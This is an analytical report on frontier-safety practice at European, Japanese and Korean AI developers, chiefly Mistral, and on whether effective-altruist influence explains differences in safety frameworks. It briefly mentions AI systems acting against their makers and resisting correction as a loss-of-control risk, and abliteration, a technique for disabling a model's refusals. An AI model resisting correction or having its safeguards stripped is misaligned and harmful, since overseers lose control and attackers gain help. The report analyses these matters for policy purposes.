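# Frontier-safety practice at European, Japanese and Korean AI developers, and what it says about the effective-altruist explanation

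## The companies, the practice and the explanation under test

Companies that build the most capable AI models differ in how much they do about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or acting against its makers' intentions and resisting correction. Several American developers publish policies on these risks, test their models for them and pay researchers to study them. Chinese developers on the whole do less. One explanation for the gap is the influence of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to do good. Part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic AI risk. In July 2026, however, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, ranked Mistral, Europe's leading developer, below all three Chinese companies in its index.

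Mistral is a French company with American, European and Asian investors, so nothing peculiar to China can account for its place. But like the Chinese companies, it developed outside the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Oxford, the main hubs of effective-altruist people and money. So did Aleph Alpha in Germany, Sakana AI in Japan, and Naver and LG AI Research in South Korea. Because these five developers are neither American nor Chinese, their records provide a test of the explanation.

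### What counts as frontier-safety practice

Frontier-safety practice is what a developer does about severe risks from its most capable models. Outsiders can observe several parts of it, most visibly the safety framework, a published policy on how the company identifies, measures and limits severe risks, and when it stops developing or releasing a model. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. For instance, a company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent needs stricter filters and better protection against theft before anyone outside the company may use it.

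The company runs dangerous-capability evaluations to learn whether a model has reached a threshold. These test whether the model can help with or carry out severely harmful acts, such as developing weapons or launching cyberattacks. The other observable parts of the practice are safeguards, research and staff devoted to severe risks, and review by outsiders. Some frameworks also cover loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. A company can address weapons and cyberattacks carefully without covering loss of control.

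Service-level safety, by contrast, concerns a deployed product and its users. It covers harmful answers, bias, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content. For example, Aleph Alpha trained its Kolibri model to withhold an answer when the evidence for one is missing, according to TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026). On a benchmark of factual questions, Kolibri avoided a wrong answer on 44% of items, against 14.8% for its predecessor. That helps a civil servant who relies on the model, but the figure does not measure whether the model could help an attacker break into a power company.

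Mistral's release of its largest model in October 2026 is an example from the frontier side. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before it published the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. A company cannot recall such a model, so the weeks before release are its last chance to find a dangerous ability and hold the model back. Such testing counts as frontier-safety practice to the extent that the testers look for what an attacker could do, and not only for bugs.

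Some measures are borderline. Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests drawn from three public test sets. Refusals can be a safeguard against severe misuse, but a refusal rate does not measure what the model can do for someone who gets past them, and a skilled user can often train them out of an open-weight model. The rate is evidence about severe risk only alongside a test of the model's abilities with refusals removed or bypassed.

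The distinction matters for any comparison between countries. A developer with a large staff for content moderation and privacy may have no policy on weapons or loss of control, so counting both kinds of work together would show much smaller differences between companies than counting only work on severe risks.

### The effective-altruist explanation and what would count against it

The effective-altruist explanation is the claim that Western companies do more frontier-safety work than Chinese ones largely because of effective-altruist people, money and ideas. Its defenders can point to all three in the history of the American laboratories.

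People who had concluded that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe took jobs at the companies building it, and some of them helped write the first safety frameworks and design the first dangerous-capability evaluations. This work costs money and can delay a product. Employees who joined because of the risk will argue for the work when managers would rather not pay for it, and companies can hire such people most easily where many of them already live.

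Donors and investors helped too. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation with close ties to the movement, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who gives heavily to work on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Money from the same circles paid for fellowships and independent groups that test models, so companies in San Francisco or London have trained candidates and evaluators nearby.

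Ideas spread further than staff or grants, and they can persuade executives who would never call themselves effective altruists. Anthropic published a framework built on capability thresholds in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and governments adopted much the same scheme. The explanation is a claim about what moved companies to act, so it is consistent with the fact that many scientists with no link to the movement worry about AI catastrophe.

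If the effective-altruist explanation is right, a developer with few ties to effective altruism should look like a Chinese developer, whatever country it works in. Comparing America with China cannot settle this, because their developers differ in law, politics, access to advanced chips, distance from the best models and habits of publishing weights, as well as in the presence of effective altruists. European, Japanese and Korean developers differ from American ones in fewer of these ways. Their governments are American allies and attend the same AI summits, and their engineers can buy the same chips. If these companies still do little about severe risks, being based in a democracy allied with the United States is not enough to produce the American pattern.

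Two kinds of finding would count against the explanation. One is that a company sets thresholds, runs the tests, pays for the research and lets outsiders check, even though few effective altruists work there, fund it or advise it. The other is that a company does little of this despite having many effective altruists or plenty of their money. The five developers were chosen for their distance from the movement, so they mainly provide evidence about the first kind.

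The test can therefore provide stronger evidence against the explanation than for it. An extensive safety record at even one or two of the five companies would show that a company can develop these practices without effective-altruist influence. If all five have thin records, that would be consistent with the explanation but wouldn't rule out others, because these companies also tend to be smaller than the American leaders, have less capable models and publish their weights. Any one of these differences could explain why they do less.

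Influence through ideas is also hard to test. Suppose a Korean company writes a framework because its government asked for one, and the government had listened to advisers who had read effective-altruist arguments. If that counts as effective-altruist influence, almost any framework would confirm the explanation and nothing could refute it. A fair test therefore requires a traceable link, such as an employee or grant from the movement, or a movement organisation that worked with the company. Government pressure then counts as a rival explanation, even if some of the same ideas contributed to it. The clearest case of such pressure is in the European Union. Providers of general-purpose models can use its voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code covers what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the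 most capable general-purpose models.

### Five developers and two comparisons

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, by September 2026 the company operated in 20 countries and had raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung Electronics, the largest equity round ever for a European technology company. Franzen reported that Mistral trained Mistral Large 4 from scratch over roughly two months on about 4,000 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. Mistral released the weights on 29 October, according to Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026).

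Aleph Alpha works on a smaller scale than Mistral. Its Kolibri model has 78.1 billion parameters and uses 3.46 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), while Mistral's model has about a trillion and uses 49 billion. In September 2026 Aleph Alpha agreed terms with Cohere, a Canadian developer, for a combined company that would employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). The companies expected to close the deal later that year, once regulators approved it. They call it a merger, but according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) it is in effect a takeover by Cohere.

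| Company | Country and founding | Size or funding | Flagship model | Weights | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France, 2023 | Valuation above €21 billion (September 2026) | Mistral Large 4, about 1 trillion parameters | Open, under a custom licence | More than 125 large companies, among them Airbus, ASML and HSBC; governments |
| Aleph Alpha | Germany, 2019 | About 200 staff | Kolibri, 78 billion parameters | Open, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence | German public administration and industry |
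| Sakana AI | Japan, 2023 | Valuation of about $2.65 billion (November 2025) | Systems that merge or coordinate existing models | Mixed | Japanese banks and other large firms |
| Naver | South Korea, 1999 | Listed company with revenue above 10 trillion won (2024) | HyperCLOVA X family | Largest models closed, smaller ones open | Users of its own search and shopping services; Korean companies and public bodies |
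| LG AI Research | South Korea, 2020 | Research arm of the LG group | EXAONE family, including K-EXAONE | Open, under LG's own licence | LG group companies |

The five are different kinds of company. Mistral and Aleph Alpha make their money by selling models and related services. Naver runs South Korea's best-known search engine and LG AI Research serves an industrial conglomerate, so language models are one business among many for both parent companies. Sakana AI made its name with research on combining models that others had trained, so other developers are partly responsible for what its systems can do.

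Several of them, especially Mistral and Aleph Alpha, sell "sovereign AI", meaning models that a government or company can run on its own machines, under its own country's law, without sending data abroad. Buyers ask about privacy, reliability and control of infrastructure. They have less reason to ask whether the developer has tested if its models could help someone make biological weapons, so the market alone rewards service-level safety more than frontier-safety practice.

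Cohere and the Emirati company G42 are useful extra comparisons. Riehl describes Cohere and Mistral as the only leading AI laboratories outside the United States and China, and they compete for the same customers. If their safety records differ, neither company size nor the sovereign-AI business is likely to fully explain the difference. Cohere's policies will also directly affect Aleph Alpha's models if the deal closes. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) reports that in late October the German retail conglomerate Schwarz, a shareholder in Aleph Alpha, was already putting billions into the Canadian company.

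G42 is based in Abu Dhabi, far from any effective-altruist hub, and has close links to the Emirati state. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. A serious safety framework at G42 would be hard to credit to effective-altruist staff, though American partners who wanted assurances before sharing technology might have influenced it.

### What the Seoul commitments promised

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul and persuaded 16 companies to make the same set of promises. The promises, set out in the two governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary and carry no penalties. The main promise was that each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

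The companies agreed on what a framework should contain. They would assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless they reduce it, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. They would also describe how they plan to keep risks below the thresholds and what they will do if a model crosses one. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. They also agreed to assign staff and resources, report publicly on their work, and explain what part outsiders play in judging the risks.

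Alongside these promises, the companies affirmed a list of existing good practices that covers both kinds of safety. It includes red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) for "severe and novel threats", as well as tools that let users recognise AI-generated sound and images.

The text gives companies considerable discretion. Each sets its own thresholds and may withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, though it should still share them with trusted parties such as its home government. The commitments also apply only to "frontier AI", which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A company whose models trail the leaders could argue that it has nothing to report. On a strict reading, Mistral Large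 4 might qualify for that exemption. In blind comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred the model's coding answers to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time. But the promise to publish a framework, which Mistral signed in 2024, had no exception for companies that had fallen behind.

Of the five developers, Mistral and Naver signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, while Aleph Alpha, Sakana AI and LG AI Research did not. Cohere, G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu also signed. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax, which appear in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

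LG AI Research signed a milder document the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), 14 companies, six of them Korean, promised to maintain internal risk-management policies, respond to safety incidents and work on watermarks for AI-generated content. They also promised to invest in AI, help small businesses and train workers. They set no thresholds and no deadline for a framework, and did not promise to withhold a dangerous model. Naver and Cohere signed both this pledge and the stricter commitments. Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Sakana AI and G42 did not sign the pledge.

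LG, Aleph Alpha and Sakana AI therefore did not break a promise if they published no framework. Mistral and Naver accepted the same obligation with the same deadline. By December 2025, METR had listed frameworks from Naver, Cohere and G42, but none from Mistral.

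## How much effective altruism there is around these companies

The five companies can serve as a test of the effective-altruist explanation only if they work at a distance from the movement, and some are closer to it than others. Japan and South Korea have very small effective-altruist groups and receive little of the movement's money. Germany has nearly as many effective altruists per head as the United States, and Paris has two organisations that work on catastrophic AI risk. The movement's ideas have spread further than its people or money, and the safety framework itself began as a proposal from a Californian nonprofit.

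### Where effective altruists live

The best available count of people involved in effective altruism is a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities. The latest edition, Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, found that 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom and 7.0% in Germany, which came third. Low- and middle-income countries together supplied about 7%, and about half of those respondents came from Brazil, India, China and the Philippines combined, so the movement is tiny in China.

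Shares of a total favour large countries. The survey had 2,078 respondents, which gives rough rates when set against rounded population figures.

| Place | Share of respondents | Respondents per million residents (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 2.1 |
| United Kingdom | 13.5% | 4.1 |
| Germany | 7.0% | 1.7 |
| Netherlands | 5.8% | 6.7 |
| Canada | 4.8% | 2.4 |
| London | 6.7% | 15 |
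| San Francisco Bay Area | 5.7% | 15 |

By this measure, the movement does reach Germany, but it is more concentrated in the United States. The Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their offices, has about nine times as many respondents per head as Germany. European members are no less committed than American ones. Among respondents in Europe outside the UK, 28% called themselves highly engaged, compared with 24% in the United States.

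The figures are rough because nobody knows the movement's true size. People with weaker ties to it are probably less likely to answer, and an active local organiser can raise a country's number of respondents. Estonia, with just over a million people, had 1.9% of respondents, while other small countries have gone from the top ten per head one year to no respondents the next. The small gap between Germany and the United States may therefore not reflect a real difference, but the gap between Germany and the Bay Area is probably too large to come from response rates alone.

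An older edition, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, had at least 30 respondents in France, or about one for every two million people. Hong Kong and Singapore were the only cities outside North America, Europe and Australasia with ten or more respondents, so Tokyo and Seoul had at most nine each. These numbers are six years old, and language may have lowered the Asian ones, since most of the movement's writing is in English.

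### Groups and grants in France and Germany

France has a small but active community working on AI risk, and some of it came directly out of effective altruism. EffiSciences, which began among university students, teaches accredited courses on AI safety and runs short intensive programmes called ML4Good. In a funding application on Manifund, a website where donors choose charitable projects, the group reported reaching 700 students in just over a year. Former participants helped repeat ML4Good twice in Switzerland and once in Germany.

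The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), in Paris, grew out of this work. Its founders wrote in their Manifund application that two years of teaching and organising had reached more than 1,000 students and steered over 30 towards AI safety. Florent Berthet, the head of operations, had co-founded and run the national group EA France. The head of research had interned at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in California.

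SaferAI, also in Paris, works more directly with companies and governments. Its founder writes in *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) that it advises on risk management, builds numerical models of the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks and grades companies' safety frameworks. A French developer could therefore get help with its framework in Paris.

The movement's donors have paid for some of this. Open Philanthropy gave EffiSciences $9,600 for programmes that encourage students to research existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, supported SaferAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $311,000 from him for the group, of which $111,000 depended on it finding matching donations. The $311,000 was less than 1% of the $34.3 million in the round.

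Some German projects receive comparable amounts. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is paying $1 million for Maksym Andriushchenko's research in Tübingen on the safety of AI agents, according to the ELLIS Institute's *Coefficient Giving*. Tallinn's list also includes $251,000 for OAISIS, a project for whistleblowers at AI companies, which receives the money through the German association Whistleblower-Netzwerk.

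Canada, where Cohere is based, looks similar. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports a grant of $412,500 over two years for research on safer AI agents. Tallinn's round included $101,000 for a safety group at the University of Toronto.

These are individual grants, not national totals, but they show that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere work in countries where the movement's donors already support AI safety. The money goes to universities and nonprofits, which can train people a company might hire and produce research it might use, but the donors get no say in what the company does. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI went to the developer itself, and Tallinn's investment in Anthropic made him a part-owner.

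### Tokyo and Seoul

Japan's effective-altruist group was small in late 2023, when members across the region shared information about their groups. Siddiqui, Lau, Obeyesekere and colleagues (2023), in *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem*, counted about seven active core members. One of the movement's funds supported two part-time organisers, and Open Philanthropy was paying for translators. The group had held a student conference with about 30 participants and published a full introductory handbook online in Japanese. It was also helping to set up an organisation for AI safety in Japan.

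The AI safety community in Tokyo overlaps with this group but also includes academics and other professionals. AI Safety Tokyo, which started in January 2023, holds a weekly seminar and works alongside Effective Altruism Japan and the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN). Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. In slides from June 2024, Takahashi (2024) said ALIGN's goal for the next year and a half was to make alignment a normal part of Japanese public discussion, research and policy.

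These groups have kept in touch with the hubs. According to AI Safety Tokyo's application on Manifund, the London company Conjecture and the Tokyo company Araya organised a Japan Alignment Conference in March 2023. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a safety-research training programme with roots in Berkeley, later came to Tokyo for a technical conference and gave ALIGN a talk on how to build up the field. Japanese researchers can therefore hear the movement's arguments in Japan.

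Money is much scarcer. Esa Koskinen, AI Safety Tokyo's volunteer director, wrote in 2026 that volunteers run most of the Japanese groups. People close to Koskinen had submitted 20 to 25 grant applications that year, and only tiny ones for venue fees had succeeded. About a dozen of Koskinen's contacts had come to Japan, done unpaid safety research for about six months, then left the field because they could not get funding. Koskinen was appealing for $2.1 million and so had an interest in showing a need for money. But Tallinn's published grants for 2025 also suggest that funding is scarce. They include $336,000 for a safety centre in Singapore and nothing for any recognisably Japanese or Korean group.

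The Japanese government spends far more. Koskinen puts the latest budget of the state-run Japan AI Safety Institute at about $56 million. The institute had 31 staff in April 2026, many on loan from companies and ministries. It publishes testing guides but had released no evaluations of frontier models, and it gives no grants to outside groups. A Japanese developer is therefore more likely to learn about AI safety from officials than from effective altruists, and the officials have so far concentrated on general testing methods.

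South Korea had even less. In 2023 its effective-altruist group met on Discord, was translating the movement's handbook with Open Philanthropy's support, and was helping to set up a Korean branch of the Against Malaria Foundation. Siddiqui and colleagues listed AI safety work in several other places, including Hong Kong and Singapore, but none in South Korea. Since then the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, has appointed a Korea representative, Scott Choi, who discusses AI safety with government and business. Choi had previously worked for 27 years in information technology, logistics and online platforms.

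The premise of the test therefore holds best in South Korea, and nearly as well in Japan. It holds less well in Germany and France, where developers have no effective-altruist hub on the scale of San Francisco but could find people from the movement nearby.

None of the five companies is on Tallinn's 2025 list, and none received any of the other grants described here. This is weak evidence that they are distant from effective altruism, because these funders mostly support nonprofits and universities. Employees' ties to the movement would matter more, but grant records cannot show whether someone on Mistral's or Naver's staff came through one of these courses or reading groups.

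### How the safety framework spread

Staff and grants are only part of the explanation. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR can be linked to the movement's donors through Tallinn's 2025 funding round, which included $548,000 for METR, most of it conditional on matching donations.

Governments then used the Seoul commitments to spread the idea to companies that METR might never have reached, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. A framework now needs the same basic parts under the EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53, so a developer can learn of the idea as a legal requirement without knowing where it came from.

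Writing a framework has also become easier. On its page *Published company policies*, METR offers sample texts, including one for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier, and invites developers to get in touch for help. A company with no safety specialists could adapt a sample in a few weeks. Having a framework is therefore weaker evidence of a company's own concern than it was in 2023, when the first companies to write one had to work out what it should contain.

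METR compared the twelve published texts on nine elements. One is model weight security, which means protecting the trained parameters from theft. Another is full capability elicitation, which means testing a model hard enough to bring out everything it can do, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look safe.

| Element | G42 | Naver (2024 text) | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | No | No |
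| Model weight security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safeguards at deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | No |
| Full capability elicitation | Yes | No | No |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for updating the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

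Only five other companies have all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia, which has its headquarters in the Bay Area, has five, the same as Naver. Elon Musk's xAI has six. So being in or near a hub does not guarantee a full framework. This counts slightly against the simplest version of the effective-altruist explanation. A defender could reply that Nvidia mainly sells chips and had less reason than a model developer to hire people who worry about catastrophe.

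A serious weakness of the count is that METR recorded only whether each element appears in a text, not whether the company does what it wrote. The count also doesn't record which dangers a framework covers. Naver's 2024 text dealt with loss of control, while G42's initial list of hazardous capabilities has only biological threats and cyberattacks. Cohere's concerns include malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code, so much of its framework is about service-level safety. A company could add several of the missing elements to such a document and still have no plan for a model that helps someone build a weapon.

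### Who wrote G42's framework

G42's written framework looks like strong evidence against the effective-altruist explanation, because it has every element that METR looked for. Its biological threshold is fairly specific. A model crosses it if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or helps design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. G42 also wrote that it must develop protective measures for biological design tools (specialised AI models for work such as designing proteins), even though there is little earlier research on how to evaluate these tools.

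But Campos says that SaferAI "co-wrote" the framework, and SaferAI has received money from one of the movement's main AI safety donors. A fair test has to count that link. The nine elements therefore can't show that a company far from the hubs developed a full framework independently. They may reflect SaferAI's knowledge of what a good framework contains as much as G42's own thinking.

Tallinn's 2025 grant, however, was for SaferAI's general support, and nothing in the grant record connects it with the work for G42. Campos also does not say how the two organisations divided the writing. G42 itself decided to bring in outside specialists and publish the result, and may have done so because of its promise in Seoul and pressure from its American partners. Effective altruists may have supplied the expertise while the demand for it came from governments and business partners. If so, the movement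 did influence G42, but would have had little effect without that outside pressure.

Mistral, unlike G42, had no framework on METR's list, even though SaferAI and CeSIA are both in Paris. Having specialists in the same city was evidently not enough. Both companies had access to the same ideas and could have called on the same organisation, so if effective altruism explains the difference, it must do so through the people a company hires or invites in.

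Companies outside effective altruism's hubs therefore had varying degrees of exposure to the movement. G42 is far from the hubs but had direct help with the text of its framework. Naver, Cohere and Mistral accepted commitments based on an idea that METR had introduced, and Mistral could also have found advisers in its own city. LG AI Research, Aleph Alpha and Sakana AI never promised a framework, so they had less exposure to the idea, though Aleph Alpha, in Germany, has more of the movement's people nearby than LG AI Research, in Korea.

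If Naver or Cohere publishes a safety framework in METR's format, the company probably copied the format, so the framework is weak evidence against the effective-altruist explanation. Work that a company cannot copy from a template is better evidence, such as a dangerous-capability evaluation with published results, a release that the company delayed because of such an evaluation, or a research team that studies loss of control.

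## Company records in Europe: Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Company records include only what a developer has promised or chosen to disclose, so a thin record may understate what its staff do.

### Mistral's rules for its users

Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025) covers people who use its models through the company's own platform and apps. It bars them from generating content about weapons development, drug trafficking, fraud or self-harm, among other things. Mistral can report violators to the authorities and suspend or close their accounts. The November 2025 text mentions phishing but has no general clause on hacking. A copy captured in September 2026 by ConductAtlas, an automated archive of companies' terms, also forbids users to compromise the security of Mistral or anyone else.

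The policy excludes Mistral's open models and any product that runs on a customer's or partner's machines. Someone who downloads Mistral Large 4 and runs it at home therefore appears to fall outside the policy, although the model's licence may set other conditions. The policy bans content related to "military and warfare", but an army that ran Mistral's software on its own servers would not break it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) names Mistral among the companies actively seeking defence partnerships.

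Mistral gives a reason for leaving so much to its customers. The first principle in its policy is that technology should be "as neutral as possible", and the second is that users should be able to choose the controls that suit them. On this view, the person who applies a model is responsible for what it does. A safety framework assumes instead that some abilities are so dangerous that the developer must act before any customer has the model.

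Mistral does accept that kind of responsibility for child sexual abuse material. In *Child abuse prevention*, a set of commitments made with the American nonprofit Thorn, the company promises to remove such material from its training data and to test models throughout development for the ability to produce it. It also promises to fix any problems before hosting a model, release models in phases, add a child-safety section to its model cards and publish progress reports. These commitments have much the same structure as a safety framework, but they cover a single harm. Mistral has no public equivalent for biological weapons or cyberattacks, and unfamiliarity with this kind of planning can't explain why.

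It is less clear how well Mistral has kept these promises. The security company Enkrypt AI reported in May 2025 that two Mistral models were 60 times more prone than OpenAI's to generate child sexual exploitation content, according to Newswav's *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*. The commitments page still has a placeholder for a Thorn document, so Mistral probably does not revise it often.

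### What Mistral discloses about its models

Leading American developers publish a long report with each major model, which covers tests of whether the model can help with weapons or cyberattacks and whether it behaves deceptively. Mistral's model cards, the documents that accompany its models, read more like product descriptions. For Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, Mistral gives the model's size, training hardware, licence and intended uses. The chipmaker Nvidia has its own card for the same model, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, which lists the training and testing data as undisclosed and leaves further testing to whoever builds the model into a product. The card for Mistral Medium 3.5 covers capabilities, access, price and licence, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. A buyer would struggle to tell from these cards whether Mistral tested the models for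 dangerous abilities.

Outsiders have also tested Mistral's models, mostly for service-level safety. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, rated an older Mistral model with a moderation filter "Very Good" on a French-language test of harmful answers. The test covers hazards such as privacy violations, sexual content and unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons warns that a good result means only that its testers found no critical weakness.

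Mistral has disclosed much more about Large 4's cybersecurity skill. When it opened a public preview on 6 October 2026, Mistral reported that the model solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. Large 4 also scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that involves reproducing a real flaw in open-source software and then patching it. Mistral explains that some of the best closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, get almost no points on this test because they refuse the task. Large 4's top score therefore reflects both its skill and Mistral's willingness to let it do this work.

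These scores are the closest thing to dangerous-capability results in Mistral's public record. An attacker also needs to reproduce a flaw before exploiting it, so the scores measure an ability useful to both attackers and defenders. But Mistral presents them as reasons to buy the model. It does not appear to have published a capability threshold to compare them with, or comparable results for biological or chemical weapons.

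The main safeguard Mistral has published for Large 4 is that it refuses malicious requests. It refused 96.6% of them in Mistral's tests, up from about 95% for the preview. On the same prompts, Mistral measured refusal rates of 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all Chinese open-weight models. These are Mistral's own measurements, and they cover only one type of harm. A model with a high refusal rate could also still give attackers considerable help, because if it will reproduce a flaw for a defender, it will probably do so for an attacker who claims to be one.

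What Mistral did in the three weeks between the preview and the release of the weights was more like frontier-safety practice. It gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version of Large 4 with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. That kind of access suits testing what the model could do for someone who has removed its safeguards. Mistral would have had no reason to provide it if it cared only about embarrassing answers.

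The published results, however, are mostly about how useful the model is to defenders. The consulting firm Booz Allen, for example, found that Large 4 matched other leading models at detecting vulnerabilities in source code. Mistral has not said which authorities took part, what they found, or what finding would have made it withhold the weights. It had announced at the start that it would publish the weights by the end of the month. It could still have changed its mind, but a fixed date puts pressure on a company to treat any problem as something to patch.

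Mistral also continued to train Large 4 during the preview, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long computing tasks, rose from 28% to 41%. People who tested it in the first week therefore used a noticeably weaker model than the one anyone can now download.

The danger added by the release depends on what attackers already had. In Mistral's own chart, open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Xiaomi score slightly higher than Large 4 on an independent index of cyber ability, at 57% and 56% against 51%. Mistral could reasonably argue that withholding its weights would have denied attackers little. A company would normally make that argument in a safety framework, with evidence, before the release.

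### The missing safety framework

The Future of Life Institute told Mistral to "publish a full safety framework and governance structure". The institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June 2026, two years after Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and sixteen months after the deadline for publishing a framework. Without a published governance structure, outsiders can't tell who at Mistral is responsible for severe risks or who could stop a release. Mistral was also one of four companies, out of nine, that did not return the institute's survey on safety teams, outside testing and whistleblower protection.

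Mistral does not seem to have published a framework since. The release of Large 4 would have been a natural occasion for one, because Mistral calls the model its most capable and one of the world's strongest for cybersecurity. The company released it with benchmark scores, the refusal rate and a short account of the red-teaming.

Mistral may have a framework that the public hasn't seen. It signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, and under the code a company gives its framework to the EU's AI Office but often has to publish no more than a summary. Private compliance would matter for judging how safe Mistral's models are, but it would not fulfil the company's promise in Seoul to publish a framework. It would also suggest that the law, rather than that voluntary promise, had led Mistral to write one.

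Mistral wants the EU to simplify that law. In a policy playbook with a foreword by its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, Mistral asks legislators to remove overlaps between digital laws and define the thresholds for systemic risk more clearly. It also wants new rules to apply only once the relevant standards and guidelines exist. Companies do need to know what a rule requires, but this condition would also let slow work on standards delay safety duties. The playbook does support some reporting, and proposes a single EU platform for notifying serious incidents, with common deadlines such as 72 hours.

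### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, eleven days after releasing Large 4's weights, Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. President Emmanuel Macron had brought governments, companies and researchers together to agree the declaration. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), names risks that are missing from most of Mistral's other documents: misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

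The signatories promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified outsiders where that is appropriate and proportionate. They will work on a clear governance structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight. They also agree to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, leaving out sensitive details. If Mistral keeps these promises, the reports on its next large model should be quite different from those on Large 4.

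Under the declaration, developers promise to be able to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. This promise has limited value for a company that publishes its weights. Mistral can switch off the copies of Large 4 on its own servers, but not those that others have downloaded. The declaration acknowledges the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, and mentions abliteration, a technique that finds the pattern of internal activity behind refusals and disables it. But it asks developers only to recognise the importance of addressing this danger while preserving the benefits of open weights, and does not say how to do so.

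Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the declaration contained no shared limits on risk and that the French Center for AI Safety thought it was too weak. The center, which grew partly out of French effective altruism, was criticising the agreement from outside. Signing also required little enough to attract companies that have little to do with the most capable general-purpose models, such as Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and Synthesia, a British company that makes AI-generated video. Cohere signed, but Google and Meta, which have both published frameworks, did not. Aleph Alpha is not among the companies listed.

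The signature is therefore weak evidence about Mistral's practice. The declaration cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork, and Mistral had already missed their main deadline. Signing does show that the company will endorse concerns about loss of control when the French president asks, at a table with OpenAI and Anthropic. That willingness can be explained without an effective-altruist employee or funder.

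### Why Arthur Mensch won't slow down

Mensch's views help explain the gaps in the record. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, he argued on X that the law should regulate applications, not the underlying models. He compared a model to the programming language C, which people can use to write malware, and governments respond by banning malware rather than C itself. The next April he told *The New York Times* that talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks, was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay and sometimes dismiss the risks of frontier AI, and have no stated strategy for keeping advanced systems under control.

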